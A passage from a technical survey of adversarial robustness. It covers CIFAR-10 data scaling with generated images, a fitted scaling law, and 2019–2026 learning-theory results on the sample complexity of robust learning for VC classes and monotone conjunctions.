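Larger datasets also need larger networks. When Uesato and colleagues added 200,000 images, robust accuracy was low even on the training images, which means the network was underfitting. Increasing its depth from 34 layers to 106 raised robust accuracy on the test set from 53.4% to 56.3%.

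In 2020, Chen and colleagues proved that robust training can fall further behind ordinary training on unaltered inputs as the number of examples grows, even when the data is perfectly relevant. They studied linear classifiers in the Gaussian and Bernoulli models, where a single coordinate is enough to show the effect. Each weight lies between −1 and 1, and training maximizes the average score, which is the label times the inner product of the weights and the input. Ordinary training then sets each weight to the sign of the coordinate's sample average. Robust training does the same if the average's absolute value is larger than ε, and otherwise sets the weight to zero.

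Suppose the coordinate's true mean is 1, its noise has standard deviation 5, and ε is 0.5. The highest expected score this coordinate can give on unaltered data is 1.

| Training examples | Score, ordinary training | Score, robust training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | below 0.001 |
| 25 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

With one example, noise makes the sample average so large that the threshold hardly matters. With 100 examples, ordinary training has nearly found the right sign, while robust training still discards the coordinate fairly often. More data eventually closes the gap if ε is below the true mean. If ε is above it, robust training eventually discards the coordinate every time and the gap grows towards 1. Discarding it is correct in that case, because an adversary could reverse it. The gap measures loss on unaltered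 inputs, so its growth doesn't imply that more data reduces robustness. On CIFAR-10, the standard accuracy of the most robust networks has risen as researchers added data.

### Robust overfitting and generated images

Another sign of scarce data is robust overfitting, which Rice, Wong and Kolter described in 2020. Partway through adversarial training, robust accuracy on new images starts to fall while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues noted in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) that stopping early gained about as much as the more elaborate TRADES objective. But early stopping only limits the loss of robust accuracy. The best network trained on the 50,000 original images alone reached 57.1% robust accuracy, while the same network trained with additional real photographs reached 65.9%.

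Gowal and colleagues closed this gap without new photographs. They trained a generative model, a program that produces new images resembling its training data, on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. They used an ordinary classifier trained on the same images to pseudo-label the generated ones, then trained a robust network on both sets. With 100 million generated images, robust accuracy rose to 66.1%.

Even crude generated images raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points. Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to each class, drew a million samples and mixed them with the original images. The samples look like blurred patches of colour. They explained the gain by arguing that extra training images should be varied and complement the originals. Standard augmentation methods produce images too similar to the originals, and most had failed to improve adversarial training.

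Better generators help more. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi et al., 2021) compared several on the same network. Images from a diffusion model, which makes pictures by gradually removing noise, added 6.3 points, while images from two other types of generator added only 1.1 and 1.6. Training on a million diffusion images alone produced more robustness than training on the 50,000 originals alone.

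*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) then changed little except the generator. FID, a common measure of image quality, is a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, ideally 0. The older diffusion model had an FID of 3.17 and the newer one 1.97. People can't see the difference, but a million of the newer images gave a medium-sized network the same robust accuracy, 63.4%, as 100 million of the older ones. The largest network reached 70.7%, and robust overfitting disappeared.

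The table tracks the record at ε = 8/255 under AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that has become the standard test. The results from Carmon and colleagues and from Uesato and colleagues aren't directly comparable because they used other attacks. "Images processed" is the total number of images passed through training, including repeats. The computation figures are estimates from a formula by Bartoldson and colleagues, who found that their kind of adversarial training takes about 7,822 arithmetic operations per parameter per image.

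| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Images processed | Operations | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best without extra data, 2020 | 267 million | none | 10 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 267 million | 100 million | 100 million | 2 × 10²⁰ | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 267 million | 50 million | 100 million | 2 × 10²⁰ | 93.3% | 70.7% |
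| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 366 million | 300 million | 500 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The first step used both more images and ten times as much computation, so the table can't separate their effects. The second step used the same network and about the same computation, so it is good evidence that image quality matters. The last step used seven times as much computation and gained three points.

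### A scaling law for robustness

To predict what further growth would buy, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They used seven generator settings with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.5. One of the formulas they fitted to the results gives the loss, a smooth measure of error that mixes performance on attacked and unaltered images, as

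loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. B and E depend on the quality of the images. For an FID of F, B = 9.89·(1+F)^(−0.28) and E = 0.48·(1+F)^0.16. Robust accuracy is then about 1.26 − 0.75 × loss.

Because the exponents are small, progress requires large increases in scale. Halving the first term takes 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes 20 times as many images. Halving both takes about 370 times as much computation.

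E is the loss that remains however large the network and the dataset become. With a perfect generator it is 0.48, which limits robust accuracy to 90%. With the best generator in the study it is 0.56, which limits it to about 84%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance, which they also put near 90%, would take about 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited perfect data. That is roughly 700 million times the computation of their record run, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024.

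The law was useful at ordinary scales, where it indicated that earlier networks were too large for the number of images they were trained on. With the same computation as Wang and colleagues used, a network of 79 million parameters reached 71.6%, beating one more than three times its size. The ceiling is much less certain, because it is extrapolated far beyond the experiments and assumes the same type of network and training method.

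### People on the same images

For the human estimate, three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the record network. The three people then classified the unaltered versions, and each scored at least 21 points higher. Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image invalid if fewer than two of the four participants recognized the original class and no person recognized it with high confidence. By this definition, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, at least two of the three people made the same mistake as the network, for instance because the attack had given the image the features of another animal.

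Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimated human average from 90.5% to 96.5%. Invalid images therefore explain part of the apparent failure on CIFAR-10, but the network trails the human average by about 17 points with or without them.

The human figures are rough because the participants were few and knew the dataset well. The attack also targeted the network, and one designed to fool people might lower their score further. The human estimate is close to the predicted ceiling of 90%, which is suggestive, but two such uncertain numbers could easily agree by chance.

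### The record in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the networks on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, with the best ordinary classifiers. The leading CIFAR-10 entry has a robust accuracy of 75.3%, only 1.6 points above the result of Bartoldson and colleagues. It uses the same network design with a modification from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024). After adversarial training, MeanSparse suppresses small variations in the network's internal features around their average values.

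| Benchmark | ε (ℓ∞) | Best robust accuracy | Standard accuracy of the same network | Best standard accuracy of any network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 network still loses about six points of standard accuracy, though some of this loss reflects differences in design. The gap is much larger on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of training images spread over 100 classes. With a tenth as many images per class, a shortage of data would be worse, but the classes are also harder to tell apart.

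The newest network on the leaderboard in Bunzel's comparison dates from 2024, so current methods may be able to beat 75.3%, the best listed result. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) is a more recent scaling study, but it includes attacks such as random perturbations and geometric masks. Results on these attacks can't extend the CIFAR-10 curve, which measures robustness to worst-case ℓ∞ perturbations.

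### How much of the gap is a shortage of data?

For the record run of Bartoldson and colleagues, which used 366 million parameters and 500 million images with an FID of 1.65, the fitted law predicts a robust accuracy of 73.7%. This matches the measured value, though partly by luck, since the law was fitted to a slightly weaker attack. The terms of the law give a rough breakdown of the remaining 26 points of robust error.

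| Source of robust error | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Floor that remains with unlimited perfect data and an unlimited network | 10 |
| Difference between generated and real images | 6 |
| Limited number of images | 6 |
| Limited size of the network | 4 |

On this account, better and more plentiful images could recover about 12 of the 26 points. If a shortage of data were the only problem, there would be no floor and no penalty for network size. If the human study is right, much of the floor comes from images that no longer show their original class after perturbation, which is a fault of the perturbation set. The penalty for network size suggests that robustness also requires larger models, which separate theorems address.

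The success of generated images also shows that the shortage of training data can be eased without collecting more photographs. Wang and colleagues added only images from a generator trained on the original 50,000 photographs. A generator can produce any number of new pictures, but it can't add information about horses or ships that was in neither those photographs nor its own design. The photographs, together with whatever general knowledge of images the generator's design supplies, were therefore enough for 70.7% robust accuracy, whereas adversarial training on the photographs directly had reached only 57.1%.

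Those 13.6 points came from using the available examples better, with ten times as much computation, so they can't be due to an information-theoretic barrier like the one in the Gaussian model. Nobody knows whether a classifier could reach 80% or 90% robust accuracy using the same 50,000 photographs. The scaling law can't be used to answer this, because it describes how one training method improves with more images, not the best that any method could do with a fixed set.

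## A class of VC dimension one, and the 2026 proof that robustness needs no extra data

The Gaussian theorem compares accurate and robust learning on one family of distributions. A distribution-free guarantee has to hold for every distribution, given only the class of classifiers and the perturbation sets. For ordinary learning, the VC dimension v determines how many examples such a guarantee requires, and any classifier in the class with the fewest training errors comes close to the best possible rate. RERM can fail to do the same for robust error.

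Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, constructed a class of VC dimension one that no proper learner can learn robustly, no matter how many examples it gets. They also found an improper learner that robustly learns every class of finite VC dimension, but their bound on the number of examples it needs could be exponential in that dimension. Two preprints from August and September 2026 removed the exponential dependence.

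### A class that defeats every proper learner

The class is built on a set of inputs, called centres here, whose perturbation sets don't overlap. The correct label of every centre is +1, and every classifier in the class labels all the centres correctly. However, each classifier has blind spots, which are points inside some of the perturbation sets that it labels −1. No two classifiers share a blind spot. A classifier is vulnerable at a centre if it has a blind spot in that centre's perturbation set.

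This class has VC dimension one. To label two points in all four ways, it would need one classifier that labels both −1 and another that labels only the first −1. Both would label the first point −1, and the construction does not allow two classifiers to share such a point. But the class can contain a classifier for every possible choice of vulnerable centres, so its patterns of robust errors can be arbitrarily rich. The usual guarantee for RERM depends on that richness, which v does not measure.

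To defeat a learner that gets n examples, Montasser and colleagues take 3n centres and keep only the classifiers that are vulnerable at exactly n of them. The data are spread evenly over 2n of the centres, and the other n never occur. One classifier is vulnerable only at the n centres that never occur, so its robust error is zero. A proper learner can't find it, for the following reasons:

1. The n examples reveal at most n of the 2n centres that occur.
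2. At least half of the centres the learner hasn't seen also occur, and nothing in the data distinguishes them from those that don't.
3. The learner must output a classifier with n vulnerable centres. Its best option is to place all of them among the unseen centres, but on average at least n/2 of them will then be centres that occur.
4. Since 2n centres occur equally often, the expected robust error is at least 1/4.

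With n = 2, for example, there are six centres and 15 classifiers. If the learner has seen two different centres, two of the remaining four also occur, and it has to guess which two don't. It has a one in six chance of guessing both correctly. On average it gets one of the two wrong and so fails on a quarter of the data.

This handles a single n. To prove the full theorem, Montasser and colleagues join infinitely many such blocks, one for each n. Each classifier labels all centres outside its own block −1, so it is useless on the other blocks, and the VC dimension of the whole class is still one. For every n, there is then a distribution on which any proper learner with n examples has a robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. One example from any of these distributions is enough for perfect standard accuracy, because it reveals the block, and every classifier from that block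 labels all of its centres correctly.

More data would eventually solve any one of these problems, since only 2n centres occur in block n, but no single number of examples is enough for all of them.

An improper learner can easily avoid this failure by taking a majority vote of any three different classifiers from the right block. These classifiers share no blind spots, so at most one is wrong at any point and the vote has zero robust error. The vote isn't in the class, because every classifier in the block has blind spots and the vote has none. The examples were therefore sufficient, and the failure came from requiring the learner to output a single member of the class.

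Adversarial training approximates RERM, so it may fail for the same reason. Whether any natural class of neural networks behaves like this construction was an open question in 2019. The construction also needs large perturbation sets. Montasser (2026) notes in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* that if each set contains at most k points, a single run of RERM succeeds with about v·log(k)/α examples, up to further logarithmic factors. Digital images have finite but enormous perturbation sets. At ε = 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values, so log(k) is about 8,700.

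### The first improper learner and its exponential bound

The 2019 learner also takes a majority vote, but it chooses the voters carefully. Its guarantee depends on the dual VC dimension v*, which swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. This is the largest number of classifiers in the class such that, however they are divided into two groups, some input gets the answer +1 from all of the first group and −1 from all of the second. v* is at most 2^(v+1) − 1, and some classes reach this limit.

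The learner has four steps:

1. Run RERM on every subset of the training set of a certain size, proportional to v. This produces a pool of classifiers, each of which is robust on its own subset.
2. List all the perturbed versions of all the training inputs. The list may be infinite, but the learner only needs one point for each pattern of right and wrong answers from the pool. The dual VC dimension limits the number of patterns.
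3. Apply boosting, a standard method for combining weak classifiers. In each round, pick a classifier from the pool that is right on more than two thirds of the list by weight, then raise the relative weight of the points it got wrong. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the chosen classifiers are right at every point.
4. Thin these out to about v* classifiers whose majority is still right at every point, and output their vote.

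The pool always contains a suitable classifier for the third step. By ordinary learning theory, the list contains about v points such that any classifier in the class that is right on all of them is right on more than two thirds of the list. Running RERM on the training examples these points came from produces such a classifier.

The vote makes no robust errors on the training set, and a sample compression argument shows that its robust error on new data is also low. The final vote depends on about v* classifiers, each trained on about v examples, so k examples are enough to reconstruct it, where k is of order v·v*. The remaining n − k examples serve as a test. A classifier with robust error above α passes this test with probability at most (1−α)^(n−k), and there are at most n^k ways to choose the k examples. The robust error is therefore at most (k·ln n + ln(1/δ))/(n − k), with probability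 at least 1 − δ.

Solving for n shows that on the order of v·v*·log(v·v*/α)/α + log(1/δ)/α examples are enough in the realizable case. Because v* can be close to 2^(v+1), this bound can be exponential in v. It is only an upper bound, though. Montasser and colleagues did not show that any class needs that many examples, and they asked whether the dependence on v could be reduced from exponential to linear.

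### Votes over resampled training sets

Two members of the 2019 team answered that question separately. Montasser did so with bagging, a technique that Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, in which many classifiers trained on random resamples of the data take a majority vote. His algorithm repeats the following steps about v* + log(1/δ) times:

1. Choose a random number t between n/4 and n − 1, and take the first t training examples.
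2. Draw t examples from these at random with replacement, so that some occur several times and others not at all.
3. Run RERM on the result.

The output is the majority vote of all the classifiers. In the realizable case, its robust error is at most of order (v + log(1/δ))/n, with probability at least 1 − δ. The dual VC dimension now affects only the number of RERM runs, not the number of examples.

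The proof relies on the fact that a vote among many classifiers can be robust even when none of them is robust alone. Each RERM may misclassify some point in the perturbation set of every new input, which would give it a robust error of 100%. But if the RERMs make their mistakes at different points, only a few are wrong at any one point, and the vote is right everywhere.

To show that blind spots rarely coincide, Montasser considers every training set the distribution could produce and the classifier RERM outputs for each. For every input x, let φ(x) be the perturbed version that the largest share of these classifiers gets wrong. (If no version attains the largest share, one that comes arbitrarily close will do.) The map φ depends on the distribution but not on any particular training set, so labelling φ(x) instead of x is an ordinary learning problem with VC dimension at most v. Each of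 these classifiers also makes no training errors in this problem, because it correctly labels every perturbation of its training examples.

Ordinary learning theory now implies that if we square the share of classifiers that are wrong at φ(x) and average over x, the result is at most a constant times v/n. So only a fraction of order v/n of inputs can have any perturbed version at which half of the classifiers are wrong. The rest of the proof replaces fresh training sets with resamples of a single one. Each resample omits a given example with probability at least 1/e, or about 37%, which is often enough to treat that example as new.

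### The counting proof

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, use a different resampling method, which they call binomial bagging. They keep each training example with probability 1/2 and run RERM on the kept examples. In the exact version, they run RERM on all 2^n subsets of the training set, and each resulting classifier gets one vote. This version is impractical to run, but it allows a short proof.

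Suppose some classifier in the class is robust on all n training examples. For each example, train the vote on the other n − 1 and check whether it makes a robust error on the one left out. Let q be the number of these errors. The claim is that q is at most 60v, however large n is.

For each of the q failures, the proof fixes a witness, a point in the left-out example's perturbation set that the vote mislabels. It then counts subsets in two ways.

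**Many subsets make many errors.** If the vote over the 2^(n−1) subsets without example i fails, at least half of those subsets produce a classifier that is wrong at the witness. They make up at least a quarter of all 2^n subsets. This is true for each of the q witnesses, so a classifier from a random subset is wrong at q/4 witnesses or more on average. Let p be the fraction of subsets whose classifiers are wrong at q/5 witnesses or more. Those classifiers are wrong at no more than q witnesses, and the rest are wrong at fewer than q/5, so q/4 ≤ pq + (1 − p)q/5, which gives p ≥ 1/16.

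**Many subsets must share an error pattern.** A classifier's error pattern records which of the q witnesses it gets wrong. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension v produces at most (eq/v)^v patterns on q points when q is at least v. The subsets from the first step make up at least 1/16 of all 2^n subsets, so at least 2^n/(16(eq/v)^v) of them must share a single pattern with q/5 or more errors.

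But a classifier is right on the entire perturbation set of every example it was trained on. Any subset that produces this pattern must therefore leave out every example whose witness is wrong in it. That fixes the status of at least q/5 examples, so there are at most 2^(n−q/5) such subsets. Combining the two counts gives

2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/v)^v.

The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only like a power of q, so q can't be large. The inequality fails whenever q is 60v or more. For v = 10 and q = 600, for example, the left side is about 10³⁶ and the right side about 2 × 10²³. The constant 60 is loose, since for v = 10 the inequality already fails at q = 350.

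If the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, the one left out serves as a new test example. A vote trained on n − 1 examples therefore has an expected robust error of at most 60v/n. With v = 10, about 60,000 examples guarantee an expected robust error of at most 1%.

This bounds the average error, and a particular training set might give a worse result. To get a guarantee with probability 1 − δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri train a separate vote on each initial stretch of the data, from the first quarter up to all but the last example, and take a majority of these votes. This requires on the order of (v + log(1/δ))/α examples.

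### When no classifier in the class is perfectly robust

The counting proof requires each classifier to be robust on all the examples it was trained on, which isn't guaranteed in the agnostic case. In that case, Hanneke and Shaeiri compare how often classifiers err on examples they kept and on examples they left out. The learner also has to keep the share of votes for each label, because a fixed threshold of one half discards too much information. It computes these shares from the first two thirds of the data and uses the last third to choose the best threshold.

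If the best classifier in the class has robust error R, the learner's robust error exceeds R by at most a constant times

√(R·(v + log(1/δ))/n) + (v + log(1/δ))/n.

Getting within α of the best classifier therefore takes at most on the order of (v + log(1/δ))/α² examples. When R is at most α, this falls to the realizable rate of (v + log(1/δ))/α.

No learner can improve on these rates for every choice of perturbation sets. If the adversary can't change anything, robust learning is ordinary learning, which needs this many examples up to constants. For some perturbation sets, robust learning can be easier than ordinary learning. Montasser and colleagues gave an extreme example in which the adversary can turn any input into any other. Only the two constant classifiers are then worth considering, and a single example is enough to choose between them, even if the class contains every possible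 classifier and has infinite VC dimension.

### Old and new bounds at v = 10

With v = 10, the dual VC dimension can reach 2^11 − 1 = 2,047. The table gives each bound's value at α = 1% and δ = 1%, with natural logarithms and all unknown constants set to 1.

| Bound | Realizable case | Agnostic case |
|---|---|---|
| Montasser and colleagues, v* = 2,047 | 30 million | 430 billion |
| Montasser and colleagues, v* = 10 | 93,000 | 390 million |
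| Montasser | 1,500 | 30 million |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri | 1,500 | 150,000 |

These figures aren't predictions of how much data anyone would need, because constants can add a lot, as the figure of 60,000 from the counting proof shows. But the constants don't depend on v, so the gap between the first row and the last roughly doubles each time v increases by one. Montasser's agnostic bound is larger than the one from Hanneke and Shaeiri because his conversion from the realizable case adds a factor of log² n.

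Both papers are preprints developed with substantial help from AI systems. Montasser reports using ChatGPT Pro and Codex to develop several of the ideas and proofs, and Hanneke and Shaeiri write that their main technical ideas emerged from an iterative process that included ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5. The realizable result is still well supported, because it has two independent proofs and one is short enough to check by hand. The sharp agnostic bound has only one proof, which relies on another 2026 preprint for a lemma about choosing thresholds.

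### The computation that remains

The 2019 learner was also far too slow to use. It needed on the order of n^v runs of RERM, which is more than 10³¹ for v = 10 and 1,500 examples. Montasser's learner needs on the order of v* runs, which can be done in parallel because none depends on another's result. That is still a lot if v* is exponential in v. Ordinary learning needs far fewer, since one run of empirical risk minimization is nearly optimal and a vote over the results of three runs is optimal.

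Montasser proved that some classes require the extra runs if the learner can access the class only through RERM. For every v and every number of examples, there are classes with v* = 2^(v+1) − 1 on which any learner that makes fewer than v* calls to RERM can have robust error above 20% with probability at least 1/3. At v = 10, for example, a learner that makes 2,046 calls can fail in this way even with a trillion examples.

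The idea is easiest to see at v = 1, where v* = 3 and the learner has two calls. In Montasser's class, at most one classifier is wrong at any given point an adversary can choose. Suppose the calls return the classifiers f and g, and consider two such points:

| | Correct label | Answer of f | Answer of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| First point, where only f is wrong | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Second point, where only g is wrong | −1 | −1 | +1 |

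The classifiers f and g give the same pair of answers at both points, but the correct labels are opposite, so no rule for combining their answers can be right at both. A third classifier would be right at both points and give the correct label a majority. For larger v, up to 2^v − 1 classifiers can be wrong at the same point, so a vote among 2^(v+1) − 2 of them can tie. Adding one more, for a total of v* = 2^(v+1) − 1, guarantees that the majority is right.

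A learner that knew the class could read the correct label from each point's description. Montasser prevents this by dividing the inputs into a huge number of blocks and randomly scrambling the points within each block. The training examples cover only a small fraction of the blocks and give no information about how the others are scrambled. The class is also so large that many classifiers are consistent with the training data, so RERM is unlikely to return the one that is robust.

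The lower bound therefore applies to learners that treat RERM as a black box, and a learner that exploits a class's structure may need fewer calls. Many natural classes also have a much smaller v*. For halfspaces, v* is about v, and for networks with threshold units it is at most polynomial in v.

For large neural networks, even v runs of adversarial training would take far too much computation, and exact RERM may be intractable. A vote over a handful of networks is feasible, but the theorems don't guarantee that it helps. Adversarially trained networks can be robust on almost all of their training images, which nearly meets one condition of the proofs. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether votes over such networks, each trained on a random half of the data, would reduce robust overfitting.

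Neither preprint shows that proper learning works in general, because the 2019 counterexample still holds. Hanneke and Shaeiri do give a condition under which a single classifier from the class is enough. The condition is that, for some fixed k and any collection of classifiers in the class, some member of the class agrees with the collection's majority wherever fewer than a fraction 1/k of the collection disagrees with it. A proper learner then needs on the order of (k·v·log k + log(1/δ))/α examples. The class with the private blind spots has no such k, because when many of its classifiers vote, at most one disagrees with the majority at any point, yet no single member of the class agrees with the majority everywhere.

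### Why the Gaussian gap is still there

The 2026 theorems are consistent with the gap in the model with two Gaussian classes, where accuracy takes one example and robustness takes about √d. For halfspaces, the distribution-free bound is of order d/α for both accuracy and robustness, but this is the number of examples needed for the hardest distribution. The Gaussian model is easier, and both kinds of learning need far fewer examples there.

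In the earlier calculation with 10,000 dimensions, three examples were enough for a robust error below 1%. The distribution-free bound for an error of 1% is about a million examples, even without its constant factor. The adversary made an easy problem harder, but the problem was still far easier than the hardest case of learning halfspaces without an adversary.

The 2026 theorems imply that, if some halfspace has zero robust error, no distribution requires more samples for robust learning than the distribution-free bound, up to constants. The hard distributions of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, where the gap between robust and standard sample requirements is a factor of d, reach this bound.

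For halfspaces, this already followed from the 2018 result of Cullina and colleagues. The new proofs extend it to every class of finite VC dimension and every choice of perturbation sets, but with an improper learner.

Whether the ceiling matters in practice depends on the data. The success of image classifiers suggests that photographs are an easy distribution for ordinary learning. If so, robust learning could need many more photographs than ordinary learning does without contradicting these theorems.

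### Robust compared with what?

The guarantees compare the learner with the most robust classifier in a given class. If every classifier in the class has a robust error of 40%, the agnostic theorem guarantees only an error close to 40%. A lower error requires a different class, which may have a larger VC dimension.

Suppose a camera adds a faint mark to every picture, and the brightness of the mark reveals the label. A classifier that compares this brightness with a threshold is perfectly accurate, and the class of such thresholds has VC dimension one. An adversary who can change the brightness slightly defeats all of them. A robust classifier has to recognize what is in the picture, and the simplest class that contains one might have a VC dimension of 1,000. Learning robustly would then take about 1,000/α examples in the worst case, compared with about 1/α for learning accurately from the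 mark. Robustness requires no extra data within either class, but the task requires more because no brightness threshold is robust, so the learner has to use the more complex class.

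## Monotone conjunctions: when robust learning needs exponentially many examples

The upper bounds of order v/α assume the usual definition of robust error, which requires a classifier to give every altered input the label of the original. If it must instead give each altered input its own true label, robust learning can take exponentially many examples, even for monotone conjunctions, one of the simplest classes in learning theory. Robust learning can also take exponentially many examples under the usual definition, when every robust classifier belongs to a far richer class than the accurate one.

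### Which label should an altered input have?

Suppose each input is either 000 or 111, with equal probability. The correct label is the first bit, and the adversary may flip one bit. The table gives the robust error of two classifiers under each definition.

| Classifier | Must match the label of the original input | Must match the true label of the altered input |
|---|---|---|
| First bit | 100% | 0% |
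| Majority of the three bits | 0% | 100% |

Flipping the first bit of 000 gives 100. The majority vote still outputs 0, the original label, but the true label of 100 is 1. The first-bit classifier correctly outputs 1.

The correct rule always has zero robust error under the true-label definition, because its predictions match the true label on every input, but it can be completely vulnerable under the original-label definition. The two definitions coincide when no allowed perturbation changes the true label. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*, consider this the normal case for images and speech.

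True-label robustness can require information that the training data don't contain. In the three-bit example, "first bit" and "second bit" both fit every possible training set, but they disagree on the input 100. If a coin toss decides which of them is the true rule, every learner has an expected robust error of at least 50%, however many examples it gets. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) generalized this argument in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*. They proved that, without assumptions about the distribution, the only classes that are efficiently learnable in the true-label sense are those with a single rule or with two rules that disagree on every input, even if the adversary can flip only one bit.

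### A rule that random examples almost never satisfy

Gourdeau and colleagues therefore turned to well-behaved distributions and a very simple class, monotone conjunctions. A monotone conjunction labels an input positive if every bit on a certain list is 1. The standard learner starts by assuming that all d bits are on the list, then drops any bit that is 0 in a positive example, since that bit can't be required. For a fixed accuracy, ordinary learning takes on the order of d examples under any distribution.

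Now let each input be 1,000 random bits, and let the rule require 20 of them to be 1. About one random input in a million satisfies the rule, so a classifier that always outputs "no" is almost perfectly accurate without any training data.

Suppose the adversary can flip 10 bits. About 59% of random inputs have at least 10 of the 20 required bits switched on, and the adversary can switch on the rest, which makes the true label "yes". A classifier that always answers "no" is wrong on these altered inputs, so its true-label robust error is 59%.

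To do better, a learner must find out which bits are required, and random examples contain almost no information about this. Suppose a fair coin toss picks the true rule from two conjunctions of 20 bits each, with no bits in common. With 100,000 examples, there is an 83% chance that none satisfies either conjunction, so every label is "no" whichever rule is true. The adversary can alter 83% of fresh inputs so that they satisfy exactly one of the conjunctions, and any answer to such an input is wrong under one of the two rules. Every learner therefore has an expected robust error of at least 0.83 × 0.83/2, or about 34%.

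If the adversary can flip b bits, the same argument works with conjunctions of 2b bits, which a random input satisfies with probability 1/4^b. The chance of seeing only "no" labels is still 50% after about 360 examples for b = 5, 360,000 for b = 10 and 380 billion for b = 20. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) gives the general result that robust learning takes at least 2^(κb) examples for any constant κ below 2 and large enough d.

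### Why the threshold is about log d

If b is log₂ d, then 4^b is d², which is polynomial in d. If b grows faster than log d, then 4^b eventually exceeds every polynomial in d. For example, when d = 1,000, setting b = log₂ d ≈ 10 makes 4^b about a million, while setting b = √d ≈ 32 makes it about 2 × 10¹⁹.

The 2019 paper proved both sides of this threshold. No polynomial number of examples is enough when b grows faster than log d. When b is at most of order log d, the standard learner succeeds with polynomially many, for one of two reasons:

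- **The conjunction is short.** If its length is at most a constant times log d, random inputs satisfy it often enough that polynomially many examples rule out every unnecessary bit. The learner finds the exact rule, so its robust error is zero.
- **The conjunction is long.** A random input then lacks so many of the required bits that the adversary can almost never switch on all of them. The learner only ever drops unnecessary bits, so it never answers "yes" when the truth is "no". All its mistakes are on inputs whose true label is "yes", and the adversary can rarely reach those.

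The proof covers uniformly random bits and any other distribution in which flipping one bit changes an input's probability by at most a constant factor.

A polynomial number of examples can still be far too many. With d = 1,000, b = 10 and 30 required bits, the adversary can make 4.9% of inputs satisfy the rule, while only one random example in a billion is positive. Each positive example rules out about half of the remaining unnecessary bits, so the standard learner needs about ten positive examples to rule out all 970. The learner would therefore have to see about ten billion examples to bring its robust error below 4.9%.

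The 2022 paper extended the positive result to decision lists, chains of if-then rules where the first rule that applies gives the answer. The method runs an ordinary learner until its standard error is so small that log d flips can't move many inputs into the region where it errs. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), a doctoral thesis, uses the same approach. The resulting bounds are very loose, and for uniformly random bits and rules with two conditions each, the polynomial for decision lists has a degree on the order of 16,000. In 2022 it was still unknown whether halfspaces on bit strings have the same log d threshold.

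### How small errors spread

Diochnos and colleagues proved an exponential lower bound for many other classes and distributions. Their proof uses concentration of measure, the same phenomenon that makes adversarial examples inevitable on a high-dimensional sphere:

1. Take two rules that disagree on at most a fraction 1/(100n) of inputs. With probability at least 99%, n training examples include none of those inputs, so the learner can't tell the rules apart. For at least one of the rules, its standard error is then of order 1/n or more almost half the time.
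2. In high dimensions, even a region of probability 1/n is close to almost every input. For random bits, an adversary can move 99% of inputs into it by flipping on the order of √(d·log n) bits.
3. To withstand b flips, the learner therefore needs a number of examples exponential in b²/d.

This bound is useful only when b exceeds √d, whereas the one for conjunctions is useful once b is slightly above log d. But this bound covers many more problems and gives a robust error above 90%, while the argument with two conjunctions can't give one above 50%.

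Halfspaces show how demanding true-label robustness can be. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian vectors, and the learned and true hyperplanes both pass through the origin with a tiny angle between them. Their labels differ only inside a thin wedge, whose edge is where the hyperplanes intersect. After a suitable rotation, an input's distance to that edge depends on only two of its d coordinates, and it is below 3 for 98.9% of inputs. In 10,000 dimensions, a typical input has length 100. An adversary who can change inputs by 3% of their length can therefore move nearly all of them into the wedge, however small the angle.

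So a learner has to find the hyperplane exactly. Diochnos and colleagues noted that this is impossible if the hyperplane's coefficients can be arbitrary real numbers. If they have finite precision, exponentially many examples may be enough.

### Asking the labeller about altered inputs

One remedy is to let the learner query the labels of inputs it chooses. This works well for monotone conjunctions. The input with all bits equal to 1 is always positive, so the learner can switch off one bit at a time and check whether the label changes. These d queries identify the exact rule.

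Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) proved in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* that the remedy fails when a conjunction can also require some bits to be 0. The learner then has no input that it knows to be positive, and to find one it must guess a long pattern of ones and zeros. For uniformly random bits, 2^b examples and 2^(b−1) questions are not enough, even if the learner can ask about inputs far from its training examples.

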